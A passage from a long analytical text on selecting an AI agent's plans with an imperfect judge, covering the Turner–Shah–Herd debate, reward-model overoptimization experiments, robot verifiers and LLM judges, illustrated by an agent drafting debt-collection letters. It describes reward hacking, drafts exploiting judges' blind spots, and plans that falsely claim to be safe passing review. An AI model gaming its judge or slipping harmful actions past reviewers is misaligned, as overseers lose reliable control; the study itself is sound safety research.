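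Turner's alternative is an agent that holds the values itself. The boy who cares about working hard foresees that talking about a video game before a maths class will distract him, so he walks away from his friends. He isn't trying to find a plan he would rate highly. Turner accepted that such an agent can still be badly wrong. One critic imagined the boy reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner replied that the boy might make such a mistake by accident but would not seek one out. If he reflected on his own thinking, he would try to avoid such mistakes, because they would lead him to work less.

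None of this rules out grading plans. Turner said that someone who considers a few plans, rates them by gut feeling and picks the best is not a grader optimizer. In Turner's rough code for an agent that values diamonds, the agent draws five changes to its plan at a time, accepts those that its own values rate as improvements, and repeats until it can find no more. If those values overrate some unusual kind of plan, this selection loop could drift toward it. Turner expected such errors to be small, since the plans that come up in ordinary thinking are nothing like the ones a deliberate search for errors would find.

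### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, agreed that systems that search widely for high-scoring plans risk finding ones the scorer wrongly rates highly. But Shah thought Turner was comparing imperfect graders with perfectly instilled values, when instilled values can be wrong too. A developer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, reward the agent for it, and so teach the agent to value pictures. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and eventually fill the universe with quartz instead of diamonds.

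Turner answered that values tolerate small errors better than graders do. Two students will probably both do well at school even if one cares a little more about grades and the other a little more about learning. But a single huge overestimate by a grader can be ruinous if the actor finds it. Shah's examples, however, involve the wrong value, and an agent with the wrong value pursues it just as hard. To avoid instilling it, developers have to evaluate the agent's plans accurately during training, which takes much the same skill as grading them well.

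Another participant replied that Turner's design still has fewer ways to fail. A design with a grader needs an actor that aims for high grades and a grader that can't be exploited, while Turner's needs only the right values. Shah thought this comparison was misleading if getting the values right requires solving the grading problem first. The participant conceded that the advantage wasn't obvious but still thought values were more promising. The choice may be less stark in practice, because a generator with good values makes a flawed ethics judge less dangerous.

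Shah also argued that a grader only has to be robust enough that the actor it faces can't exploit its errors. A good grader would have access to the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan, and would reject plans that make the actor much more capable without improving the grader to match. At the workshop, a judge that could read the accounts might be robust enough for this generator but might not be for a later model that writes subtler threats, so a designer who upgrades the generator would have to test the judge again.

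Turner and others pointed out that people usually consider only two or three plans. Shah replied that considering so few is not safe in itself, because the plans aren't random and their safety depends on how they were generated. There would be some reason to trust them if they closely resembled plans that had worked before, or came from a set that someone had good reason to think safe. If a generator learned its style from aggressive debt collectors, all four plans it writes could be threats, and a small n would not help.

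In the same debate, Wei Dai doubted that holding the values oneself gives much protection. People hold their own values and consider few plans at a time, yet they still invent cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner replied that most of these cases are caused by other people who profit from spreading such ideas. That is a fair point about cults, but an agent that reads email from debtors also faces people who profit from its mistakes.

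### Herd's case for review

Seth Herd, who proposed having fresh copies of a language model review an agent's plans, was more hopeful about judges. Herd argued in 2023 that a copy bent on harm would have to outsmart a whole system of other copies. Herd also claimed that there is no direct optimization pressure toward deception as long as nobody trains the agent further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A model could still get a plan past the reviewer by describing it as very safe and beneficial, but Herd saw no obvious pressure on models to do this. Herd did mention an indirect pressure, since developers will want a review that costs little and doesn't veto too many plans.

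The claim is right about the generator, which stays the same if nobody trains it, but wrong about the agent as a whole if the agent picks the plan with the best review. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing against an imperfect score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its stored instructions. Keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate the scorer's mistakes among them, even if nothing in the system represents those mistakes, and a single best-of-n call can do this without any learning. A plan containing a false claim that it is very safe could be selected this way, as the workshop's threat was.

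Herd's claim is still right in one important way. As Wahi notes, best-of-n can only return what the generator wrote, while training can make very unlikely outputs common. An agent that writes nine drafts will almost never produce an exploit that appears once in a billion drafts.

Herd's reviewer also vetoes and revises plans more than it ranks them. Vetoing a plan and drafting another works like taking the first acceptable option, so the optimization pressure depends on how strict the reviewer is. If 1% of drafts are exploits that always pass, and 90% of ordinary drafts pass too, about 1.1% of approved actions are exploits. Herd listed the developers' dislike of vetoes as a danger, but it keeps this pressure low by favoring a lenient reviewer. However, a lenient reviewer may also pass plans that are plainly bad.

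Sending a plan back with criticism adds a different kind of pressure, because the generator can then revise the plan to fit the reviewer's criteria. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored an essay and commented on it, another copy rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Neither copy had been trained to deceive the other. People with a humanities background then rated every version by the same criteria. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two sets of scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation.

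The gap was smaller with GPT-4, but better models may not avoid the problem. *COBALT* (2026), a study of code generation, gave more recent models feedback from faulty tests and found a considerable amount of such behaviour. Training on examples with faulty feedback only partly reduced it. Rewriting a model's standing instructions can have a similar effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimizer made a model pad its explanations with words the judge scored highly.

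The essay experiment supports Herd's preference for fresh reviewers. Pan and colleagues had another copy of GPT-3.5 rate each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge guiding the rewrites and the human raters also became statistically insignificant when judge and writer saw different amounts of the history. But the fresh copy's scores never influenced the rewriting. A fresh reviewer that decides which plans go ahead is also subject to optimization pressure, and this experiment doesn't show how accurate its scores would remain.

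Herd's later essay *System 2 alignment* gives further reasons for having a fresh copy of the model review a plan. A model that reviews its own plan tends to approve it, and it may have adopted a bad goal during a long chain of reasoning. But the essay assumes that developers will use reinforcement learning on the agent's reasoning, so the condition behind the no-pressure claim no longer holds. It describes an OpenAI method in which a second model scores answers by how well they follow written rules, and training reinforces the answers that score well. Herd thinks such methods might work but says it is too early even to guess the odds.

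### Generators that aim at the judge and generators that don't

A generator's drafts can depend on how the judge scores if developers trained the generator on those scores, if its prompt describes the judge, or if it receives the judge's comments between drafts. The workshop's generator is a blind sampler, meaning it has no information about the judge and would write the same four letters if there were no judge.

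Turner's argument about grader optimization applies to generators that deliberately aim for a high score from the judge. Narrowing the search is weak protection against them, because even the first draft may be an exploit. Hiding the judge's instructions and comments from the generator could help more, and the main test becomes Shah's test of whether the judge is robust enough for that generator. Armstrong's argument about rarity applies best to blind samplers, which produce exploits at a rate that doesn't depend on the judge. Reducing n directly lowers the risk from these samplers, but hiding the judge from them has no effect.

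A blind sampler also differs from the exhaustive search that Armstrong and Turner feared. In the debate over Turner's argument, one participant compared two ways of getting GPT-3 to produce a long text in praise of a company. Asking for an essay would usually give a reasonable one, but the participant expected a search of all possible texts for the best-scoring one to give something like the word "good" repeated hundreds of times. Best-of-n is much closer to asking for an essay than to searching all possible texts.

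Some evidence suggests that a blind sampler seldom finds an exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 families of tricks that can fool models that grade mathematics, such as answering with a single bracket or just the words "Thought process:". A small model not trained to use these tricks used them in 19 of 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200. At that rate, a set of nine drafts would include one about 0.1% of the time. This is reassuring about crude tricks, but the rate for ethical exploits could be far higher, because plenty of debt collectors write threats in a caring tone, while few people would ever answer a maths problem with a bracket.

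Lyu and colleagues then deliberately made the model produce the tricks more often by adding them to its training examples, and trained it against several judges. They predicted which trick the model would exploit first by multiplying how often it produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest product came first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six. For a blind sampler, this product is the chance that a draft is an exploit and the judge accepts it. A designer therefore needs to measure how often the model produces each trick, as well as test whether the judge accepts it.

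Rare exploits are a greater risk in selection than in training. In the main training runs, no trick became established if it was expected to earn fewer than about two rewards per batch of 256 answers. Best-of-n has no such threshold, because the agent will carry out even a single exploit if it outscores the other drafts.

Many generators will fall between the two types. A model may know nothing about the workshop's judge but have been trained on answers scored by other language models. If it learned in training that a caring tone gets high scores, and the workshop's judge has the same weakness, its drafts will exploit the judge more often than chance. Shah's question about where the plans come from matters most for these generators. A designer could partly answer it by checking first drafts against independent ethical ratings, with and without a mention of the judge in the generator's prompt.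 If exploits are more common when the prompt mentions the judge, the generator is at least partly tailoring its drafts to the judge, and limiting n will not be enough.

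## Experiments with reward models and simulated verifiers

Testing whether a wider search makes an agent's choices worse requires a gold standard for judging them. Gold standards for ethics are hard to obtain, so most researchers have studied easier cases: reward models that imitate a larger model, problems with checkable answers, and simulated robots. In these cases, the selected candidate's score tends to overstate its quality more as n grows. Quality sometimes falls and sometimes just stops improving. An average over many tasks can hide large losses on a few.

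### A gold model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI established the basic design for these experiments in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote many responses to each prompt, a proxy chose the best of n, and the gold model scored the choice.

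As n increased, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The results fit a short formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gold score of the chosen response, measured relative to the average for unselected responses. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of optimization pressure explained earlier. The coefficient α is the initial slope, which shows how much a small amount of selection improves quality. The proxy's score rises more steeply, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference as the regressional Goodhart effect, in which selection favors noise as well as quality. The coefficient β measures how strongly the gains reverse as d grows. Since independent, normally distributed noise never causes a reversal, they attribute β mainly to the extremal effect, in which selection reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

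The formula puts the peak at d = α/2β, and quality returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because d is the square root of the divergence, doubling it takes four times the divergence, and because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, that takes many more drafts. If quality peaked at nine drafts, as in the earlier worked example, then under the formula it would return to its starting level at about 500. In the worked example this happened at about 42, because every exploit was very bad and outscored every honest draft. With real reward models, quality seems to have fallen more slowly than that, at least on average.

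Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one hardly changed the divergence at which quality peaked or the gap between the proxy and gold scores, but neither generator had been trained to exploit the proxy's errors.

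Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d), fit these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form found for best-of-n, fit about equally well.

The original paper found no clear rule for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues derived one and tested it, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies that chose among as many as 8,192 responses. As predicted, the highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in its training data. Adding data therefore improves safety slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only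 40%.

### When quality falls and when it levels off

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can be optimal with the right n but that a large n leads to reward hacking, a result similar to Sriraman and Block's. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways quality can change as n grows: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper repeated the gold-model experiment with very small proxies and 12,600 responses per prompt, and some of the curves had a peak. Where a proxy consistently disagreed with the gold model, it was best not to select at all.

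Khalaf and colleagues also argue that the curve can turn at most once. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a more careful version in *Whether or Where?*. They showed that the best-of-n curve cannot turn more often than a plot of the drafts' average true quality against their rank by score. A judge with several flaws at different ranks might still produce several turns.

On real data, Gui and colleagues found that performance rarely fell as n grew. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per question, the few falls were all in code generation. They also tested four reward models on two sets of maths problems, with 256 answers per problem. No model given both the question and the answer showed a clear fall. On the harder set, one model given only the answers peaked at n = 4 instead of 64, and had lost about six percentage points of accuracy by 256. The loss almost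 disappeared when the researchers kept the usual layout and masked the question, so the unfamiliar format probably caused more of the loss than the missing question did.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found much larger losses when they raised n to as much as 512. With their main reward model, accuracy on a set of school maths problems peaked at 79.3% and ended at 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning problems, it peaked at 17.3% and ended at 1.7%. Gui and colleagues saw no clear fall on the same school maths problems with up to 256 answers from a different generator, so the choice of models probably matters. The wider search may also explain part of the contrast, especially with Gui and colleagues' 32-response tests. Results at a small n are weak evidence about a larger n, because if a scorer's flaw affects only the top 0.5% of responses, the winner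 comes from that group 15% of the time with 32 responses and 92% of the time with 512.

### A robot that chooses its actions by score

The closest published test of action selection uses a simulated robot arm. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model turned camera images and a written instruction into N candidate movements, with N from 1 to 75. A verifier simulated each candidate for five control steps and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and task progress. The robot carried out the top-scoring movement and then chose again, for up to 200 steps. For each setting, the robot attempted 20 tasks at three difficulty levels, ten times at each level. Some tasks required it to avoid obstacles or a simulated human hand.

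The researchers deliberately put errors into the verifier. One version misjudged the positions of objects, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction. Two others assumed that the arm responded more weakly or more strongly than it did. They compared these versions with a verifier that had no errors. The robot always moved in the accurate simulation, so the researchers could count how often it broke a safety rule, whatever the verifier had predicted.

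Searching more candidates helped slightly, on average, with the three faulty verifiers. Going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1% and raised the share that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With the perfect verifier and 75 candidates, 4.5% of attempts had a violation and 49.8% were completed safely. The faulty verifiers achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

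In some groups of tasks, results got much worse with more candidates. In the most difficult tasks near a simulated person, with the verifier that overestimated the arm's response, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75, and safe completion fell from 82% to 70%. When the robot had to place a banana and the verifier underestimated the response, it always finished the task but broke a safety rule in four of ten attempts with five candidates and in eight of ten with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and ten attempts is a small sample. With 18 attempts per case, safe completion near the simulated person still fell, from 77% to 64%, but a similar reversal in obstacle avoidance became weaker.

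To examine how unsafe actions get past the verifier, the researchers also applied a safety-first rule to saved sets of candidates for 40 of the cases. They discarded every candidate that the verifier expected to break a rule, then took the remaining one that made the most progress. Any unsafe action selected this way is one the verifier missed. With the misjudged positions, missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

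Part of this rise may come from which decisions are counted. The count leaves out decisions at which no candidate looked safe, and there were 268 of these with five candidates but none with 75. If an agent with a veto writes enough drafts, one of them will likewise look safe and get past the veto.

Under the ordinary scoring, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 with one of the other two errors and from 16 to 42 with the other. Since total violations fell slightly, the wider search seems to have replaced unsafe actions that the verifier detected with ones it missed.

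These errors were artificial, and errors that a scorer learns in training can be worse. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained scorers on preferences between clips of simulated robots. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, picking the highest-scoring of 16 or more slightly varied actions was worse than taking one at random, for both opening a drawer and sliding a plate. For the plate, it was already worse with four candidates. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every number of candidates they tried.

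Scorers that were accurate on ordinary test pairs could still be unreliable when a planner used them to choose actions. One scorer, trained on a person's comparisons, reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs. A planner that searched hard for high scores from it never opened the drawer in 20 attempts, although the unselected behaviour it started from opened the drawer every time. Another scorer was 88% accurate on test pairs, but among the actions the planner was choosing between, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true result. An ethics judge that does well on a standard set of moral questions could fail in the same way on an agent's own drafts.

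### Softer selection and refitted weights

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies, both with 75 candidates. The first was soft best-of-n, which draws a candidate at random, weighted by score. For each verifier, the table shows the setting they highlighted out of the four they tried.

| Verifier | Violations, top score | Violations, soft choice | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft choice |
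|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges positions | 9.8% | 8.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| Underestimates the arm's response | 7.8% | 5.2% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Overestimates the arm's response | 9.5% | 7.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Perfect | 4.5% | not reported | 49.8% | not reported |

The soft choice did better in every row, but the best setting differed between verifiers, and a very soft choice lost most of the benefit of selection. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the best of four settings was picked using noisy scores from the same attempts. In two rows, safe completion is higher than with the perfect verifier. These differences are small enough to be chance, but real ones are possible in principle, because the perfect verifier, though a better proxy, is still a proxy that looks only five steps ahead and counts progress as much as safety.

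The researchers also refitted the weights on safety and progress to find those that would have picked the best actions in saved decisions. With the new weights, 43 of 50 attempts at the difficult tasks near a simulated person were completed safely, compared with 34 for soft selection with the original weights. Across all evaluation cases, violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4% with the verifier that overestimated the arm's response, but rose from 3.2% to 5.1% with the one that underestimated it.

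For the verifier that misjudged positions, the fit set the weight on safety to zero, presumably because the verifier's safety predictions were too noisy to help. Violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. If a designer blends an ethics score with a score for bringing in money, such a fit could likewise give the ethics score zero weight because it is unreliable. It would be better to repair the judge.

### How a prompted ethics judge differs from a reward model

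A reward model is trained on comparisons, often of responses similar to those it will later score. A prompted ethics judge has been trained on a very wide range of text, but perhaps never on people's comparisons of the kind of draft it is judging, such as debt-collection letters. Its broad knowledge should help with unusual drafts, but its only information about the designers' standard comes from the prompt.

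In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) measured how much special training improves small judges of creative writing. A judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with a larger gold model on 60% of story pairs before training and 83% afterwards. Current judges are usually far larger, so the 60% figure is not an estimate for ethics judges.

The content of the comparisons may matter as much as their number. When Bakshi and Bose took half of their 500 comparisons from the planner's own behaviour, the hard-searching planner opened the drawer in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 11 of 20 before. Designers of an ethics judge could similarly try adding reviewed examples of the agent's own drafts to the prompt.

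A reward model's score has many decimal places and rarely ties, whereas a judge asked for a whole number from 0 to 10 will often give several drafts the same score. Ties weaken the optimization pressure, because the agent has to choose among the top drafts in some other way, but they also lose information about how the tied drafts differ.

Bakshi and Bose traced the failure of their 97% accurate scorer to 55 of its 300 training pairs, whose members the person could not tell apart. The robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 attempts when all 300 pairs were in their true order, but in none when only the other 245 were. At the workshop, a tie between the reminder and the instalment offer would do little harm, but a tie between the reminder and the threat would leave the decision to chance.

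An ethics judge can also reason before it answers, and could check a letter against the accounts if it had access to them. Reward models may make little use of even the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that truncating the question lowered the average best-of-16 result by only 0.4 points, to 66.1.

It is unclear whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found less severe reward hacking in models trained against small reasoning judges than in those trained against non-reasoning judges, although quality declined in both cases. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but training against judges that answered directly produced a better peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their two kinds of judge also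 learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

In both studies the generator learned from the judge, so they are weak evidence about best-of-n selection. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proved that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can be worse for training than a less accurate one.

A reward model may overrate long or polished answers. An ethics judge that can follow arguments can also be misled by them. For example, it might believe a false statement in a letter that a lawyer has approved the letter. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge whose criteria aren't based on actual outcomes can drift toward rewarding fluent form over results.

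*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits prompted judges of maths answers, and that the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions. Such solutions are common, unlike the crude tricks that Lyu and colleagues studied, so even a generator with no information about the judge would give it many chances to accept one by mistake.

The generator and the judge may also share errors, especially if they are the same model with different prompts. A model that classifies a threat in caring language as considerate while generating it will probably rate it as considerate too. All the models in the 2022 experiment came from one family, and Gao and colleagues warned that correlation between reward models might keep their results from applying elsewhere.

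An audit can also be less reliable when the auditor and the scorer share errors. Bakshi and Bose had a person compare 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and used the answers to decide how hard the planner should search. The robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 attempts when the author who had labelled the scorer's training data made the comparisons, and in all 10 when the other author made them.

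The largest difference between these experiments and ethics judging is that ethics judging has no gold standard. Gao and colleagues could score any response, and Khattar and colleagues could rerun their simulator, but nobody can check the ethics of a letter in either way. Without independent ratings, a designer cannot tell where quality peaks as n increases.

A small audit helps. When Bakshi and Bose used the true results to label 100 comparisons, the planner succeeded in every attempt at both the drawer and the plate. However, 100 pairs of letters contain only 200 drafts. If one draft in 1,000 is an exploit, there is an 82% chance that the audit contains none. Rating the winners instead of random drafts would be much more efficient because, with 64 drafts per decision and exploits that always win, about 6% of the winners would be exploits.

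### Which results should carry over

The gap between the winning draft's score and its quality should also grow as n increases with an ethics judge. This growth requires only that the judge's errors vary from draft to draft, and it appeared both with learned reward models and with simulators that had incorrect physics. An ethics judge's own scores are therefore poor evidence that a larger n is helping.

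Quality may fall as the number of candidates grows, but the number at which it starts to fall should not carry over from one setup to another. Harm began at 4 candidates for the sliding plate and somewhere after 30 for the robot near a simulated person, while most of the tests by Gui and colleagues showed no harm within the range they covered. The values of α and β depend on the scorer and its training data, so the reward-model literature can't provide a safe n for an ethics judge. A more accurate judge should generally allow a search over more candidates before quality falls, as larger proxies did, provided it is more accurate about the drafts that score highest.

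The finding that a larger generator does no extra damage is the least likely to transfer. The generators of 2022 could not target the proxy's weaknesses, but a current model may be able to predict accurately what sort of letter another language model will approve.

The robot study is probably the best guide for an agent that handles many kinds of situations. If so, a wider search would make the average decision slightly better but some kinds of decisions much worse, and more of the remaining harm would come from actions the judge had rated as safe. A developer would have to break the results down by situation to notice these changes.

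## Experiments with language models as the selecting judge

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used a prompted language model to select among candidates, as the ethics-judge design would. Their judges rated chatbot answers, maths solutions, computer programs and research reports, but never the ethics of an action. Many of these judges agreed fairly well with a reference overall but were much worse at picking the best of several similar candidates. In one experiment, a wider search greatly raised the judge's rating of the winner but barely improved the winner itself.

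### Agreement overall and within one decision

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much a judge helps when it picks the best of four answers. The 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. One Llama model generated three of the answers, under two different sets of instructions, and a larger Llama model generated the fourth. GPT-5 rated each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these ratings with reference scores included in the data.

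Across all the answers, the ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many developers would accept. The measure that matters for selection is recovery, which is the judge's improvement over a random choice as a share of the improvement a perfect choice would bring. Recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

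The overall correlation of 0.47 is misleading because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model. A judge can agree with the reference across the whole data set by rating the first kind of prompt higher than the second, but that doesn't help it choose among four answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation. At the workshop, a judge could be right that letters to bankrupt customers tend to be harsher than letters to forgetful ones and still be unable to tell which of today's four letters to send.

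In the earlier model with normally distributed quality and error, recovery equals the correlation within a decision for any number of drafts, which would give 27% here. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of the pairs it could have separated. For example, if four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the agent picks at random and gets 0.74 on average.

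The choice of test cases can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four. A test that mixed honest letters with blatantly dishonest ones like candidate D would overstate an ethics judge's ability in the same way. Avoiding D is useful if the generator writes such letters, but it is poor evidence that the judge can detect C.

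Better judges recovered more. On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% with GPT-5.2, and newer models may do better. For all five judges in this comparison, the correlation within prompts was lower than the overall correlation.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still rate one as better when it compares them directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, again with GPT-5. Asking which answer was better, instead of scoring each separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately bad one. But when the separate scores tied and the reference favored one answer, the side-by-side judge nearly always picked a winner and was right 78.5% of the time.

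It is less clear that this works with more than two candidates. In a smaller test with four answers per prompt, the judge compared all six possible pairs, and recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. But recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% in an incomplete set of comparisons from the larger experiment. GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% in one of these tests and about 21% in another with the same scoring method, so none of the figures should be taken as typical.

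For an ethics judge, fewer ties would also remove the limit that ties put on exploits in the earlier example. This would do more harm than good if the judge prefers the letter containing the threat when it compares the letters side by side.

In Landesberg's data, having a person decide whenever the top two scores were close was hardly better at catching mistakes than having them decide on randomly chosen prompts. It captured 5% of the extra benefit that an ideal choice of prompts would have brought. Asking the judge to give a range with each score, and referring the prompts with the widest ranges, captured 26%. When the top scores were close, the answers were often about equally good, so a mistake did little harm. The more harmful mistakes could occur when one answer had a clear lead, as at the workshop, where C beat the instalment offer by 0.7 points.

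### Drafts that look alike

An agent's drafts usually come from one generator, so they tend to resemble each other more than answers from different models do. Landesberg tested this case in a pilot with four answers from a single model. The overall correlation was strong, at 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot used only 24 prompts, so the exact recovery figure is unreliable.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, studied the same difficulty on a larger scale with a test called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and contradicts itself if its preference between the two answers changes. The test needs no reference scores, but it measures only consistency, so it can't detect errors that a judge makes consistently.

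Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, changed its verdict with the order of the answers on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from six models of varying ability, and on 25% when one model wrote all six. Across the judges, inconsistency roughly tripled. On questions about safety, the closest category to ethics, Gemini's rate rose from 10% to 27%. Human judges were no more consistent, at 15% and 33%, but different people judged the two orders, so their figures include ordinary disagreement.

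Some of this inconsistency is harmless. If the reminder and the instalment offer are about equally good, it hardly matters that their order in the prompt decides which one the agent sends. The inconsistency is dangerous when drafts look alike but differ greatly in quality, as they can. Candidate C, for example, comes from the same generator as the honest letters and has the same layout and polite tone.

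In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice a serious flaw in otherwise identical work. They copied records and reports produced by research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find. In each copy they planted a single flaw, such as an invented finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the copy. The best judges did so for 45.7% of flaws in reasoning, 54.5% in tool use and 47.5% in reports. Ties counted as failures, so these figures can't be compared directly with a coin toss. Two models scored 0% on reasoning, presumably because they gave both versions the same mark nearly every time.

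Accuracy dropped further when the judge had to pick the original from a set that also contained four to seven flawed versions, and it dropped most for the long records of how an agent had worked. Some drop is unavoidable, because a judge with an independent 80% chance of ranking the original above each of five flawed copies would rank it first only about a third of the time. The test is also harsher than the workshop's situation in one respect, because only one candidate was sound, while most of the workshop's letters are honest. If the workshop's judge misses the flaw in C and ties it with the other letters, the damage is limited, but it is much greater if the flaw makes the letter more attractive.

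The results by type of flaw are more worrying for the workshop. Claims that the agent's sources did not support were among the harder flaws to detect in tool use, and the best judge caught 52% of them. Candidate C has this flaw, because its claim about the wages conflicts with the accounts.

Judges did better when they scored one step at a time. GPT-5.4, for example, detected 55.7% of reasoning flaws this way and 37.1% when it scored whole records. An ethics judge that rates each action before the agent carries it out already works step by step. However, the judges in *Time to REFLECT* were better at noticing some flaws, such as drifting off topic, when they saw the whole piece. A judge that sees only the next letter might miss a series of individually mild letters that together amount to harassment.

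### Convincing wrong answers

The studies so far show judges missing differences in quality. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows what happens when optimization finds answers that a judge wrongly accepts. In a form of self-play, a small Qwen model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained to write more answers like those it had accepted. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the process.

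After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. The model was wrong about as often as before, but the judge accepted more of its wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the pass rate did not inflate, so rewarding approval caused the inflation. With a Gemma model in both roles, the effect occurred in only three of five training runs that differed only in their random seed.

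Zhou had deliberately told the model to answer without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left room for a large gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy. That gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason first, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, and the gap was only 0.09. A generator that rarely writes bad letters would similarly keep the average gap small, but the few bad letters could still be ruinous.

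Self-play changes the generator, which the workshop's agent does not do, so Zhou repeated the experiment without any training. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, the same model judged whether each program was correct, and hidden tests checked the one it selected. With one program per problem, the judge approved a little under half of the programs and 27% passed the tests, a gap of 20 percentage points. With 16 to choose from, the judge approved nearly 90% of the programs it selected but only 29% passed, a gap of 58.8 points.

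The judge's verdicts depended heavily on how Zhou worded its instructions. On the same programs, a Llama judge approved too few of the winners under a strict prompt (a gap of −0.11) and far too many under a lenient one (+0.72). A larger Qwen judge reduced the gap from 0.588 to 0.378 but did not eliminate it.

In this experiment, quality stopped improving as the search widened, whereas it fell for some of the reward models described earlier. Landesberg's distinction suggests one reason. The 16 programs for a problem may have been nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which would leave the judge little to choose between even if it was good at telling easy problems from hard ones. The judge may also have been unable to tell good programs from bad ones within a problem. Zhou's averages fit both explanations.

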